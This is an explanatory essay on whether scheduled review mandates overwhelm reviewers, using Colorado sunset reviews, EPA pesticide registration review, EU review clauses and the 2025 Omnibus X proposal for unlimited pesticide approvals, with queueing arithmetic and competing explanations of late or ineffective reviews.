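# Whether periodic review mandates overwhelm the reviewers they rely on

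## What a scheduled review is and who carries it out

A periodic review mandate is a legal duty to re-examine something at fixed intervals or by a fixed date. Legislatures require such reviews for government agencies, statutes, product approvals and licences. They reason that a decision may not stay sound and that nobody will reopen it without a deadline. Before such laws existed, William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, proposed to President Roosevelt that every agency should be abolished within ten years of its creation, before the industries it regulated could capture it. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a history written for the US Congress, retells Douglas's account, in which Roosevelt was delighted by the idea but did nothing.

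Scheduled reviews now cover state rules for barbers, EU directives, weedkillers and heart valves. Rules and proposals for artificial intelligence apply the same approach to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These reviews take the form of recurring evaluations, which repeatedly reassess a model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards or behaviour after an initial assessment.

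### The parts of a mandate

A mandate has six parts: the item under review, the interval, the reviewer, the standard the reviewer applies, the body that acts on the result, and the default. The default is the legal consequence of an unfinished review, which may be expiry, extension or no change.

In 1976 Colorado passed the first American sunset law, a type of law that ends an agency, programme or rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. By 1982, McMurtry notes, 36 states had some version, though a third of them had dropped the practice by 1990. One recent Colorado review covered the state's Public Utilities Commission, which oversees energy, water and telephone companies, railways and ride-hailing firms, and was due to expire on 1 September 2026. The Colorado Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform (COPRRR), part of the state's Department of Regulatory Agencies, carried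 out the review.

*The Sunset Process* (Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, 2026) describes the steps. COPRRR reports by 15 October of the year before the sunset date. If it wants the agency to continue, it must show at a public hearing that the public still needs the regulation. A legislative committee then decides whether to introduce a bill, and the two chambers decide whether to pass it. If no bill passes, the agency has one year to wind up its affairs and must refund part of the fee for any licence that would have outlasted it.

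COPRRR's *2025 Sunset Review* (2025) came out on its due date with 23 numbered recommendations to the legislature. The first was to keep the commission but review its parts separately from then on, because it was "too large and multifaceted to conduct a thorough and helpful sunset review." COPRRR proposed reviewing transport in 2030, water and telecommunications in 2033, pipeline safety in 2035 and energy in 2037.

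Lawmakers did not take this up. The bill as introduced, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Sunset Public Utilities Commission* (2026), kept the commission whole and extended it to 2037. The final act, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1326* (2026), brought the date forward to 2033 but still listed the commission as a single item. Smaller recommendations survived, such as permission to send official correspondence by email. Lawmakers dropped a larger one, on financing utility projects with cheaper bonds, after the utility Xcel Energy and a coalition of business and labour groups opposed it, as KUNC reported in *Bill reauthorizing utilities commission passes, stripped of some contentious provisions* (2026). Unless the legislature changes the schedule, the next review will again cover the whole commission, which the last reviewers thought too big.

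*Sunset Legislation in the States* puts the typical state review cycle at four to twelve years, while Colorado allows up to fifteen for an existing agency and ten for a new one. Reviewers may set a long interval even when they find much to fix. COPRRR gave energy the longest interval of any sector although it had many major recommendations there. It reasoned that lawmakers were changing energy law so often that a review in the middle of the changes "can be of limited value", and that they could act on energy at any time without a review.

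### Review clauses and product approvals

The European Union usually schedules reviews through a review clause, which requires a report on a law or an evaluation of it by a set date. The law does not expire on that date, even if the report never arrives. The European Commission, the EU's executive, carries out the review. The European Parliament and the Council, which pass the laws, receive it and may amend the law or leave it alone. One example is the Commission's evaluation of the Noise Directive, which deals with citizens' exposure to noise.

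Review clauses are common and often vague. The European Court of Auditors (2018), in *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, checked 34 laws from four policy departments and found a clause in 32 of them. Some clauses required a "review", others a "review of the functioning and effectiveness" or a "review of all elements", and the institutions had no common definition for these terms. One law required an evaluation after three years, another an implementation report only after ten. The standard is clear only where the Commission carries out a full evaluation, because its guidelines require a judgement on effectiveness, efficiency, relevance, coherence and the added value of EU action.

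The remaining family consists of products that a regulator has already approved. In the United States the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review every registered pesticide at least every 15 years, a duty that Congress wrote into the pesticide statute in 2007. The standard is the one for first approval, that the product does its job without unreasonable adverse effects on people or the environment. EPA's *Registration Review Process* runs through several stages:

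- EPA opens a public file with a preliminary work plan and takes comments for at least 60 days.
- It orders any missing data from the manufacturer and drafts a risk assessment.
- It publishes a proposed decision, again for comment, and often an interim decision.
- It issues the final decision once the rest is complete, including, where necessary, consultation with the federal wildlife agencies about endangered species.

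EPA's review of 4-CPA, a chemical that restricts root growth in germinating mung beans, is a small example of a scheduled review from start to finish. Aidala (2026) reports in *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* that EPA assessed the risks from food, work and home use and found none. EPA issued its final decision on 28 September 2026, three days before the statutory deadline, under a docket number dating from 2014.

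Review deadlines matter more under European product rules because the approval itself expires. Under the EU's 2009 pesticide regulation, an active substance gets a first approval of up to ten years and then renewals of up to fifteen. The 2017 regulation on medical devices set a five-year maximum for device certificates. A renewal is a new decision that lets a time-limited approval, certificate or licence continue. Without one, a manufacturer loses the right to sell unless the old approval is extended. In the United States, a pesticide can stay on the market while its review is unfinished, according to EPA. The public then relies on an old safety judgement until the review is complete.

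None of these schedules rules out a triggered review, which starts in response to an event or new evidence. EPA, for example, acts on urgent risks at any stage of a pesticide's scheduled review.

### Who does the reviewing

In many American states the reviewers are legislative staff or state auditors. Washington State uses the staff of its Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee (JLARC), which has equal numbers of members from each party. According to JLARC's *Guide to Sunset Reviews* (2025), the programme under review sets its own performance measures and collects the data, and the staff carry out the review one year before the programme's end date. They answer questions listed in the statute, including whether the programme meets its targets and whether it duplicates someone else's work. Colorado's reviewers work in the executive branch, and in the 2025 case they belonged to the same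 department as the commission they reviewed.

Pesticide reviews need toxicologists and ecologists, and EPA employs its own. EPA's *Completed Registration Review Actions for FY 2025 Quarter 1* lists seven actions by three of its divisions, on subjects from the insect repellent DEET to viruses that kill *Listeria* bacteria. None of the seven was a final decision. EPA's scientists have to wait for manufacturers to send data and for the wildlife agencies to give opinions.

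The European Commission makes heavy use of outside contractors, who write supporting studies before Commission staff produce the official report. Contractors add capacity, but staff still have to write the brief and judge the result. The Court of Auditors found that this checking was uneven. Every evaluation in its sample had a steering group drawn from several departments, but other kinds of review rarely did, even though many also contained evaluative work.

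In the EU, private certifiers called notified bodies review medical devices. National authorities designate these firms, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. Fees let a certifier hire when demand grows, which a legislative audit office cannot do. They also make the certifier commercially dependent on the company it reviews.

### Workload and perfunctory reviews

Whether a review schedule is feasible depends on the review load and reviewer capacity. The review load is the number of items due each year multiplied by the effort each one takes. Reviewer capacity is the amount of review work that the available qualified staff can complete in a year. When load exceeds capacity, either overdue reviews build up or reviewers spend less time on each one.

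Suppose an office has eight analysts who each work 1,500 hours a year, 12,000 hours in all, and a proper review takes 600 hours. The office can finish 20 reviews a year. If the legislature schedules 25, the office either falls five further behind every year or meets every deadline by cutting each review to 480 hours. An outsider who looks only at the dates will notice the backlog but not the shortened reviews.

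Actual workloads are harder to compute because items differ so much in size. For the 2026 session, Colorado Legislative Council Staff listed 16 agencies and functions and six advisory committees due for review. The law on barbers and cosmetologists counts as one item, and so does a utilities commission with authority over 2,633 companies and other entities. EPA had 726 pesticide cases in its first 15-year round, about 48 a year on average, including one for 4-CPA, which is used on mung beans.

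A perfunctory review meets the formal duty but could hardly have changed the outcome. Nobody can observe this directly. Four signs can be checked, though each can mislead on its own.

Hours per item is the most direct measure if the office keeps time records and compares items of similar difficulty. A short review of a simple product may be adequate.

A reader can check in the published report whether a review states its methods and the gaps in its data. In the Court of Auditors' sample, only a little more than half of the reviews described both how the reviewers had collected their data and how they had analysed it, and two thirds acknowledged limits in the data. The evaluation of the Noise Directive was one of the better ones. There was no earlier impact assessment to use as a baseline, so the evaluators used the first round of noise maps. They also tested how their results changed with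 different assumptions about how much of the benefit was due to the directive.

EPA's reviews change the outcome fairly often. EPA (2021) reported new risk limits for 70% of the conventional pesticides with a decision, and EPA (2023) counted cancellations of some or all uses in more than 15% of cases. One unchanged outcome, such as 4-CPA's, proves little, because the pesticide may simply be safe. But a regulator that renewed hundreds of products in a row without changing any of them would invite suspicion.

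Of 77 reports that the Commission sent to the EU's lawmakers, the Parliament reacted to 17 within six months and the Council to 27. The auditors took these figures from agendas and minutes. They noted that lawmakers may use a report later or in another setting, so the figures are minimums.

### Late, thin and ignored reviews

People who complain that scheduled reviews do not work may mean several separate failures, including lateness and thinness. A late review misses its date, as most of those in the Court of Auditors' sample did. The cause may be too many items or too few staff, but it may equally be a manufacturer or a national government that was slow to send data. A thin review has too little work behind it, perhaps because the reviewers cut corners to meet the deadline or because the data did not exist. Even a long review can be thin. COPRRR's report on the utilities commission runs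 to more than a hundred pages, but COPRRR thought that a thorough review of the whole commission was out of reach.

Those with the power to act may ignore a review even when it is punctual and sound. In November 2013 the Commission published a review of the rules for approving motor vehicles. It acknowledged that the official emissions test might not represent real driving, so cars on the road could exceed the legal limits. Two months later, the Commission's impact assessment for a new proposal on vehicle emissions took no account of this finding. The Dieselgate scandal, over Volkswagen cars rigged to pass such tests, broke in September 2015. Heeding the review might not have exposed the fraud, but giving the reviewers more time would not have helped, because they had already found the weakness. Colorado partly guards against reviews being ignored by requiring the legislature's lawyers to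 draft a bill from the reviewers' recommendations, though lawmakers can still remove those recommendations.

Views differ on whether fixed schedules give reviewers more work than they can do well. One view is that they do, because every item comes up for review whether or not anything has changed. Another is that the schedules are reasonable but governments employ too few people to meet them. A third is that reviewers mostly cope, but their reviews have no effect because nobody has to act on the findings.

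## The view that fixed schedules overload reviewers

People who blame fixed schedules start with a calculation that a legislature could do before passing the law. The number of items divided by the interval in years gives the reviews due each year, and multiplying that by the effort per review gives the load. The statute fixes the number of items and the interval for decades, but reviewer capacity depends on yearly budgets, and effort per review tends to rise as scientists find new things to test for. If the load exceeds capacity, the backlog grows by the difference every year.

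EPA's first round of pesticide reviews had 726 cases, or about 48 a year for 15 years. If reviewers could finish only 30 a year (an invented figure, not EPA's record), they would complete 450 in that time, and the second round would begin with 276 cases, more than a third of the first round, unfinished.

If products may stay on sale while they wait for review, nothing forces the office to catch up. It gets back to each product about every 24 years (726 divided by 30), although the legal interval is still 15. Even if the government doubled the staff, so that they finished 60 reviews a year, the backlog would shrink by only about 12 a year and would take another 24 years to clear. If new testing requirements made each review a quarter longer, the original staff would finish 24 a year instead of 30, with no change in the law or the budget.

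### Waiting times below full capacity

An office does not need to be short of staff on average for reviews to wait. Some reviews take longer than planned and some files arrive in bunches, and reviewers catch up only with whatever time they have to spare. The simplest formula in queueing theory expresses this for one office that takes files in order, where *u* is the share of capacity in use:

average wait = time per review × *u* / (1 − *u*)

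At 80% use, the fraction is 0.8 divided by 0.2, so a file waits on average four times as long as a review takes. At 95%, it is 0.95 divided by 0.05, so the average wait is 19 times as long as a review. Less than a fifth more work has made the wait almost five times as long. At 100%, the formula gives no finite answer because the queue keeps growing.

The wait in months or years also depends on the size of the office. The table applies the formula to a large office that can finish 50 reviews a year and a small one that can finish two.

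| Share of capacity in use | Wait at an office finishing 50 a year | Wait at an office finishing 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 week | 6 months |
| 80% | 1 month | 2 years |
| 90% | 2 months | 4½ years |
| 95% | 4½ months | 9½ years |

Small offices therefore need much more slack than large ones. This matters in the European Union, which divides pesticide reviews among national authorities, some of which have very few specialists.

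The formula assumes that files arrive at random, but scheduled reviews do not. If files arrive at even intervals, the average wait falls by a little more than half, though it still rises more than fivefold as use goes from 80% to 95%. Few schedules are that even, and the same experts usually handle new applications too, which arrive whenever companies send them.

### Items that start together

Fixed schedules often bunch reviews together. When a new law covers everything already on the market, all the review periods start on the same day and, unless someone staggers them, end on the same day too.

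Suppose an authority can finish ten reviews a year and approves 45 products in the year a law takes effect, each due for review every 15 years. The average load is only three reviews a year, but all 45 fall due at once. If manufacturers send in their files three years before the deadline, reviewers can finish 30 in time and the other 15 will be late. Reviewers could start earlier, but then they would be judging older evidence. Fifteen years later, all 45 products fall due together again.

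The obvious remedy is to stagger the review dates. The Colorado reviewers who wanted separate dates for the parts of the utilities commission were asking for a version of this. Staggering has to happen early, because once the files have bunched up, the only ways to spread them out are to review some ahead of time or extend others.

### The European Commission's case on pesticides

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) is the fullest official statement of the overload view. It would end the time limit on most EU approvals of active substances, the ingredients in a pesticide that act on the pest. The proposal is part of Omnibus X, a package of changes to food and feed law. The Commission has also proposed ending fixed terms for medical device certificates.

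Each expiry date creates work for both the EU, which approves the substance, and national governments, which authorise the products that contain it. To renew an approval, the manufacturer must apply at least three years before it expires. One member state, called the rapporteur, drafts an assessment, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food risks, runs a peer review of it. Once the substance is renewed, national authorities must also renew the product authorisations.

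The Commission argued that this cycle occupies experts the EU needs elsewhere. It reported that participants at a 2023 workshop found that member states devote significant resources to systematic renewals, because approvals would lapse without them. National authorities miss most of their legal deadlines because they lack resources. New substances then wait even longer, and some applicants cannot find any country willing to act as rapporteur. The Commission expects new substances to be less toxic than old ones, so it considers the delay harmful to health and the environment as well as to business.

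The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, states that "Capacity is locked into routine calendar-driven tasks". It reports that every approved substance had by then gone through at least one full assessment, and that many had gone through one renewal and a few through two. The same intensive procedure applies to each substance whatever its risk. In the staff's view, this work uses up capacity without a matching gain in protection.

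EPA's record is mixed evidence for that last claim. The long review of 4-CPA changed nothing, but most of EPA's decisions on conventional pesticides brought new risk limits.

The Commission has stronger evidence that deadlines are missed than that renewals are the cause. The figures behind its statement about missed deadlines came from member states and Norway and covered product authorisations from 2017 to 2020, not renewals of substances. The Commission also cites mutual recognition, the procedure by which one country accepts a product that another has authorised, which by law should take four months. The staff document gives a typical time of seven to ten months, or about twelve in newer data from companies. Renewals may well be crowding out this work, but the staff also blamed extra paperwork for applicants who do not hold the original authorisation. The proposal's case for attributing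 so much of the delay to renewals is based mainly on what officials reported at the workshop.

Biocides, which include disinfectants and insect repellents, are a better example. In May 2000 the EU began a ten-year programme to assess all the active substances already on the biocides market. It later extended the deadline to 2014, then 2024, then the end of 2030. The European Commission reported that the programme was only 51% complete by 1 September 2025. Finishing on time would require more than four times the average pace so far.

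Meanwhile, approvals granted early in the programme have started to expire. National authorities are now working on renewals of substances they have already assessed, some for a second time, while products containing substances not yet assessed under the programme remain on sale under national rules. The overload view predicts this, because fixed expiry dates mean that experts must return to the files they know best. However, the Commission listed too few staff as only one of the causes, along with poor applications, late data from companies, unresolved scientific questions, changing technical guidance and new criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones.

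Late renewals can also help established manufacturers. The law protects a company's studies for a period, during which competitors must pay for access or repeat the work. According to the European Commission's staff, a late renewal decision on a product can extend that protection. Makers of generic pesticides estimate that delays and unclear rules together cost them about €14.8 million a year.

### What would stay on a schedule

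Under the proposal, several kinds of pesticide approval would keep an end date. These include approvals of "candidates for substitution", which are substances with worrying properties that the EU wants farmers to replace with safer alternatives, and approvals of substances that fail the normal criteria but that farmers need against a serious danger to plants. The existing exception for such substances allows approval for up to five years, but the EU has never used it. The EU could also set a time limit on any other substance if the risk assessment gave reason to. All national authorisations for products would remain temporary, so a good part of the recurring work would continue.

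For the remaining substances, the Commission would replace the calendar with reviews that it chooses to start:

- It could put a substance through a full renewal procedure, as part of a work programme drawn up after consulting EFSA and considering requests from member states.
- It could order a targeted reassessment limited to particular questions. This would also be available for substances that still have an end date.
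- It could open a review at any time under Article 21 of the 2009 pesticide regulation, as it already can.

Companies would still have to report harmful effects, and national governments could still withdraw products or take emergency measures. A substance could therefore lose its approval at any time, but only if somebody first decided to reassess it. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, objected in its opinion *Food and feed simplification omnibus* (2026) to leaving that decision to the Commission and the member states. The committee wanted EFSA to have the right to call for a reassessment too, and adopted the opinion by 171 votes to two.

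The relief for reviewers would come late. According to the staff document, 210 substances were already going through renewal in December 2025. All of those procedures would continue under the new rules. The first substances that the Commission's staff expected to benefit are 31 whose approvals expire between 2033 and 2035, about ten a year. Their manufacturers would otherwise have to apply for renewal between 2030 and 2032. They include the widely used weedkiller glyphosate, which France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden jointly assessed last time.

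The proposal would also let rapporteurs ask EFSA for help with their drafts, because many national authorities lack the necessary expertise. The Commission's staff expected this to cost EFSA nothing extra, since unlimited approvals would save it work. But by the staff's dates, much of that saving would not begin until around 2030, while requests for help could start as soon as the law applied.

It is also uncertain how much expert time the change would free. The staff estimated savings of €49.6 million a year on renewals of non-biological substances, but that is money manufacturers would no longer spend on dossiers and fees. A dossier for a chemical substance costs about €8.5 million before fees. The reviewing authorities receive the fees, which come to at least €2 million a year for the 31 substances. They would lose that income along with the work, so experts would be free for new applications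 only if governments went on paying for them.

### Where the proposal stands

*Amending certain Regulations* (2025), the European Parliament's official summary of the proposal, confirms that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an equal say in the decision. By December 2026 the Council had settled its position, but Parliament had not.

Governments disagreed about unlimited approvals from the start. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, proposed a compromise that would keep them only for low-risk substances. The Council adopted that approach in its negotiating position of 30 September. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026) reports that other substances would get 15 years at first approval, up from a maximum of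 ten, and 25 years at later approvals, up from 15, with some exceptions. Biocides would have the same terms and keep their expiry dates.

Longer intervals between scheduled reviews can stop an overload from getting worse, but without extra staff they do little to clear reviews that are already late. Moving from a 15-year to a 25-year cycle cuts the number of reviews due each year by 40%. In the example of 726 items, the annual number falls from 48 to 29, just under the 30 that the hypothetical office can finish. The backlog would stop growing, but the office would have capacity for less than one extra review a year to work through the 276 already waiting.

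In Parliament the file passed to the agriculture and environment committees. Their lead members, Dorfmann and Picaro, wrote a draft report, which PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides, published in a table beside the Commission's text. Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026) reported that in mid-September 573 researchers, doctors and other experts asked Parliament to pause its work pending an independent assessment of the package. The experts questioned the backlog argument, citing a statement by EFSA that a modest increase in its resources could speed up the work significantly. PAN Europe argued that the scheduled renewals were worth keeping because they had led to the removal of 54 substances since 2011.

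Members had still not set a date for the vote by 14 October, according to *MEPs pause a vote on an EU pesticides bill* (Fox, 2026). On 23 November, 52 learned societies and medical organisations from 16 countries publicly warned of the health risks and asked for an independent evaluation. The next day, Boursorama reported in *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026) that Parliament would not vote before 2027. That afternoon, about a thousand people marched against the package in Strasbourg (Mao, 2026, *Avec Omnibus X, le futur sera encore pire !*). Sandin (2026), in *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid*, attributed the delay to members' difficulty in agreeing on a compromise.

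The postponement means the EU institutions cannot meet their agreed target, recorded in a Council of the EU document, of finishing all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026. The Council and Parliament cannot begin talks on this package until Parliament has a position, and in the meantime the existing limits of ten and fifteen years remain in force.

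## The rival views: too few staff, or no one who acts on the findings

The European Commission's critics agree that about 200 pesticide renewal applications are waiting, but they blame a shortage of staff rather than the schedule. Some scholars of auditing and of state legislatures think many reviews would be formalities even if there were fewer of them, because the people who receive them have no use for the results.

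### EFSA's staffing estimate

The most specific evidence for the staffing view is a letter from Nikolaus Kriz, EFSA's executive director. Benoît Biteau, a member of the French parliament working on a resolution about the Commission's package, had asked what EFSA needed to clear its backlog of 200 applications. Kriz replied on 8 May that this would take about eight years with existing resources, but could take three with 50 more staff and €15 million (Kriz 2026, *Omnibus X*).

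Reviewers finish 25 applications a year at eight years and would finish about 67 at three. Fifty new people would therefore add about 42 a year, or a little over four-fifths of an application each. At that rate, 30 people could finish the current 25 a year. EFSA and the authorities of 27 countries almost certainly have more than 30 people working on renewals, so the estimate assumes that new staff would each finish more applications than the present staff do.

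Kriz blamed the delays mainly on a shortage of staff at the rapporteurs, the national authorities that draft the assessments. About 120 of the 200 applications were still with them, and the other 80 or so had reached EFSA's peer review. A short-staffed authority delivers its draft late, and the draft may be weak. When the peer reviewers ask for more information, the same few people have to assess it and revise the draft. EFSA staff who helped with drafting could save time on both the first draft and the revision. Part of the money would buy automation and assessment tools for EFSA and the member states, so the 50 people would not produce the whole gain.

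Kriz's eight-year figure depends on all rapporteurs working "as diligently as possible", a generous assumption given what he wrote about their resources. He said that how much the 50 experts would achieve depends on how often rapporteurs ask EFSA for help. The rules already allow them to ask, so a lack of legal permission is not what is holding up the 120 applications.

The staffing figures also predate the letter. According to Biteau, an EFSA official named de Sèze gave the French parliament the same numbers, 50 experts and €15 million, in 2023. Kriz confirmed them but did not explain how he had worked out the three years or say whether the €15 million was a yearly sum or a total. A total of €15 million would be €75,000 per application, while €15 million a year for three years would be €225,000. Both amounts are small compared with a manufacturer's €8.5 million dossier.

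Biteau also asked how many staff EFSA would need to stop the backlog from coming back. Kriz answered that this was difficult to predict and would depend partly on the final text of the package. A rough estimate can start from the number of active substances in the EU, which is about 450 according to Agence Europe's *MEPs begin discussions on pesticide authorisation procedures*. About a tenth are candidates for substitution, which need renewal at least every seven years, and most of the others can go 15 years between renewals. That makes about 33 renewals a year on average, eight more than reviewers now finish. At the rate Kriz's figures imply, the EU would have to keep about ten of the 50 new posts permanently.

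Clearing 200 applications in three years would also bunch the next round of renewals, unless the EU gave some of the substances shorter terms.

### What campaigners made of the letter

PAN Europe presented the letter as a judgment on the Commission's plan. Its press release of 13 May, *Omnibus*, compared three years with more staff to eight years "under the Commission's proposal for unlimited approvals". Changeur's news agency report, *EFSA proposes alternative to unlimited pesticide authorisations in EU*, credited the story to PAN Europe in its headline but presented the comparison as EFSA's own estimate.

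Kriz did not make that comparison. Biteau had asked how long the 200 applications would take if the package passed as drafted, but Kriz's answer of eight years referred only to existing resources. PAN Europe also tied the three years to hiring experts and rejecting incomplete applications, whereas Kriz tied them only to staff and money. Moore reports in *Simplification Sandwich* that Kriz later said he had been speaking generally, not about the package. A few weeks before the letter, Kriz had told the Parliament's environment committee that he supported the aims of the Commission's proposal, as Agence Europe reported in *EFSA Executive Director supports more targeted, risk-based approach to pesticides*.

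The campaigners still have a point, because the proposal does nothing for applications already under way. Without new staff, those applications would take about as long as before, and it is unclear whether there would be new staff. Agence Europe's *Olivér Várhelyi wants to accelerate authorisation procedures for pesticides* reported that Várhelyi, the commissioner for health and animal welfare, told members of the Parliament in March 2026 that the Commission planned to recruit about 100 people to support EFSA. That is twice the number in Kriz's letter, and it is hard to reconcile with the staff document's forecast of no extra cost to EFSA.

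Dropping the applications would be quicker than either course. PAN Europe accused the Parliament's lead members of proposing this in their draft report, "effectively abandoning around 200 ongoing renewal assessments".

### Incomplete applications and the burden of proof

Kriz wrote that rejecting incomplete applications, which needs no new money, would cut the work of both EFSA and the member states. Each rapporteur decides whether an application is complete enough to admit. Biteau noted that the assessment currently pauses while the company supplies what is missing. If the approval would expire in the meantime, the EU routinely extends it, so a company loses little by submitting a poor application.

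This remedy reduces the effort each review takes, so it isn't really about staffing. Defenders of scheduled renewal like it because it leaves the schedule alone. For it to work, rejection would have to be a real threat, but a rapporteur who turns down the file for a widely used product may end its approval, and farmers and manufacturers would object.

People who want to keep the schedule also argue that it rightly puts the burden of proof on companies. PAN Europe's *Food and feed safety simplification omnibus* (2026) makes this argument most fully. Under the present rules, a company that wants to keep selling a substance must show by a set date that it still meets the safety criteria. The company pays for new studies and must submit the past ten years of peer-reviewed research on the substance's effects. If the evidence is not good enough, the EU may not renew the approval. With an unlimited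 approval, a regulator or an independent scientist would first have to find grounds for suspicion, mostly in published research and monitoring data that the public pays for.

The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a few studies suggest, but do not prove, that a fungicide harms amphibians. At a renewal, the company has to resolve the doubt or lose the approval. Without a renewal date, the fungicide stays on sale until the Commission decides that the doubt justifies a reassessment. PAN Europe expects the Commission to demand strong evidence before reassessing, and complains that the Commission has not always opened a review when member states asked for one.

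The proposal would shift less of the burden than this suggests. It would change who has to argue for starting a full renewal, but if the Commission selected a substance for one, the company would again have to submit data and prove its case.

In the present system, staff shortages weaken the burden of proof that PAN Europe describes. When reviewers are late and the EU extends the old approval, the legal requirement for new proof has no effect until the review is done.

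### Why governments do not hire

The Commission does not dispute that reviewers are short of staff. PAN Europe concludes that the EU should fix the shortage, since nobody has shown that renewals cause the delays. It also cites independent scientists who assessed the package for the Dutch parliament and found no evidence that it would speed up authorisations.

The staffing view less easily explains why the shortage has lasted so long. One reason may be that a rapporteur's government pays for experts whose work serves all 27 countries. The government could recover the cost through higher fees, but then companies might go elsewhere. The European Commission found that some companies got pesticide products authorised in a country with low fees and then asked countries with higher fees to recognise the authorisation, without ever selling the products in the first country.

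If governments will not pay for the reviewers a schedule needs, the schedule is too heavy in practice, even if it would be reasonable with a full staff. In that case, the overload and staffing views are two accounts of the same shortfall. Their supporters disagree about whether legislators can change the budget more easily than the calendar, and about how much protection the public would lose with fewer reviews.

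### A review that Congress did not hold

Some required reviews would take almost no staff. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US president can declare an emergency to gain special powers, such as blocking foreign assets. At least every six months while the emergency lasts, each house of Congress must meet to consider a vote on ending it. Members need no laboratory data or outside contractors to do this. About 30 emergencies were in force at the start of 2019, so each house had about 60 reviews due a year, and members could have dealt with most of them in a few minutes.

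For more than 42 years neither house held a vote on ending an emergency. By then, the emergency over Iran, which President Carter declared in November 1979, had passed 78 six-month review dates. The House of Representatives finally voted in February 2019 because President Trump's opponents wanted to end the emergency he had declared eleven days earlier to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, not because a review was due. Both houses voted to end it, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

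Lack of interest, unlike overload, can explain 42 years without a vote, since most of these emergencies were the basis for sanctions that few members wanted to lift. But Congress also lacked power. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without presenting its resolution to the president. Congress then amended the Act, so a president can now veto any attempt to end an emergency. Members may have skipped reviews that they expected to have no effect.

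The six-month clause had no effect while nobody cared about the subject, but it gave opponents of the border emergency a second chance to force a vote. They used it in September 2019, when both houses again voted to end the emergency and Trump again vetoed the resolution.

### Auditing as ritual

A staff report can also be a formality, even if it is on time. The best-known account of how this happens is *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics. He was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

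Power started from the problem that when an auditor finds nothing wrong, an outsider cannot tell whether the auditor missed something. Auditors therefore defend their work by showing that they followed the accepted procedure. Checking every patient's treatment or every lecture would cost too much, so auditors check the organisation's own systems of control, such as its records, targets and complaint procedures. Organisations respond by producing records that are easy to check.

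In Power's account, auditing goes wrong in two ways. Some organisations set up an office to deal with the auditors while everybody else works as before, so the audit affects nothing important. In others, staff reorganise their work around whatever the auditors measure. Either way, the audit reassures the public without giving it much reason for confidence. If a scandal follows, governments tend to order more auditing.

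Scheduled reviews can share these features. In Washington State, programmes set their own measures for sunset review and so strongly influence what the reviewers can find, although there may be no other affordable way to conduct the reviews.

Power's argument is hard to test. A purely ceremonial review looks the same as an effective one when the thing under review is sound, and he relied on cases and interpretation instead of comparing organisations that had audits with similar ones that did not. He was also writing about auditing in general, not legal deadlines. Some scheduled reviews do more than reassure, as the restrictions that followed pesticide reviews show. Lawmakers' reactions are closer to what he described, since the European Parliament and the Council respond to only a minority of the reports they receive.

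### Sunset review as a bargaining tool

Lawmakers may want reviews for reasons other than learning whether an agency works well. In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, the economists Brian Baugus and Feler Bose asked why American legislatures spend several hundred to several thousand working hours on a review that usually leaves the agency in place. They collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014. About a fifth of the reviews (104) ended the board or law. Ohio accounted for 79 of these, largely because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states the share was 11%, and four of those states ended nothing in 48 reviews combined.

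Baugus and Bose considered four explanations. One is the official purpose, to get rid of waste. They cited a study by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spend slightly less than others, but the difference could be due to chance. Another is that politicians want to look tough on bureaucracy and expect few real results, which is close to Power's idea of ritual. The economists could not rule this out but doubted it, since talking about licensing boards wins few votes.

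They had expected to find a form of extortion, in which lawmakers threaten a board to attract donations and favours from the profession it licenses. This would be easiest where party leaders sit on the committee that decides and the majority party has packed it. Of the 25 states for which they could find this information, only one met both conditions. They concluded that some extortion occurs but that it does not explain sunset laws.

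The explanation they preferred concerns the balance of power between the legislature and the governor:

- The legislature creates an agency, but the governor runs it, and over time the agency drifts towards what the governor wants.
- Most state legislators work part-time and know much less about the agency than the people who run it. By the economists' count, only three states have legislators who do the job full-time on a full-time salary.
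- Lawmakers could cut the agency's money, but it usually sits inside a larger department, and few people believe a threat to the whole department's budget.
- A sunset date makes a narrower threat possible. If lawmakers do nothing, the agency ends, so the governor and the interest groups that want to keep it have to offer them something.

On this account, a legislature can get what it wants without ending many agencies if it ends one often enough to make the threat credible, as when Texas let its dental licensing board lapse. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 reports, Baugus and Bose counted seven renewals with significant changes, five with none, two abolitions and one postponement.

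If Baugus and Bose are right, it is a mistake to judge sunset reviews only by how many agencies they close or how thorough the reports are, because an agency that knows a review is coming may change its ways before the reviewers arrive. The evidence for this is thin, however, because Baugus and Bose did not measure whether agencies drift towards the governor or move back before a review. They relied partly on lawmakers' statements that sunset review gives them more influence, and lawmakers are not neutral judges of that.

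The theory also applies only where the law makes something expire. Nothing expires under an EU review clause, so the clause gives the Parliament no such hold over the Commission. American national emergencies lapse each year unless the president renews them, but because that choice belongs to the president, the deadline gives Congress no bargaining power.

### Where the three views part

Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the wrong one can do harm. Hiring more reviewers is a waste if nobody will act on their reports. Cutting scheduled reviews because reports arrive late gives up protection that a modest increase in staff might have saved. The three explanations lead to different expectations on five points:

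| Disputed point | If there are too many reviews | If there are too few reviewers | If nobody acts on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why some states gave up their sunset laws | They put too many agencies on the schedule | They gave the reviewers too few staff | Lawmakers gained too little from the reviews, whatever their number |
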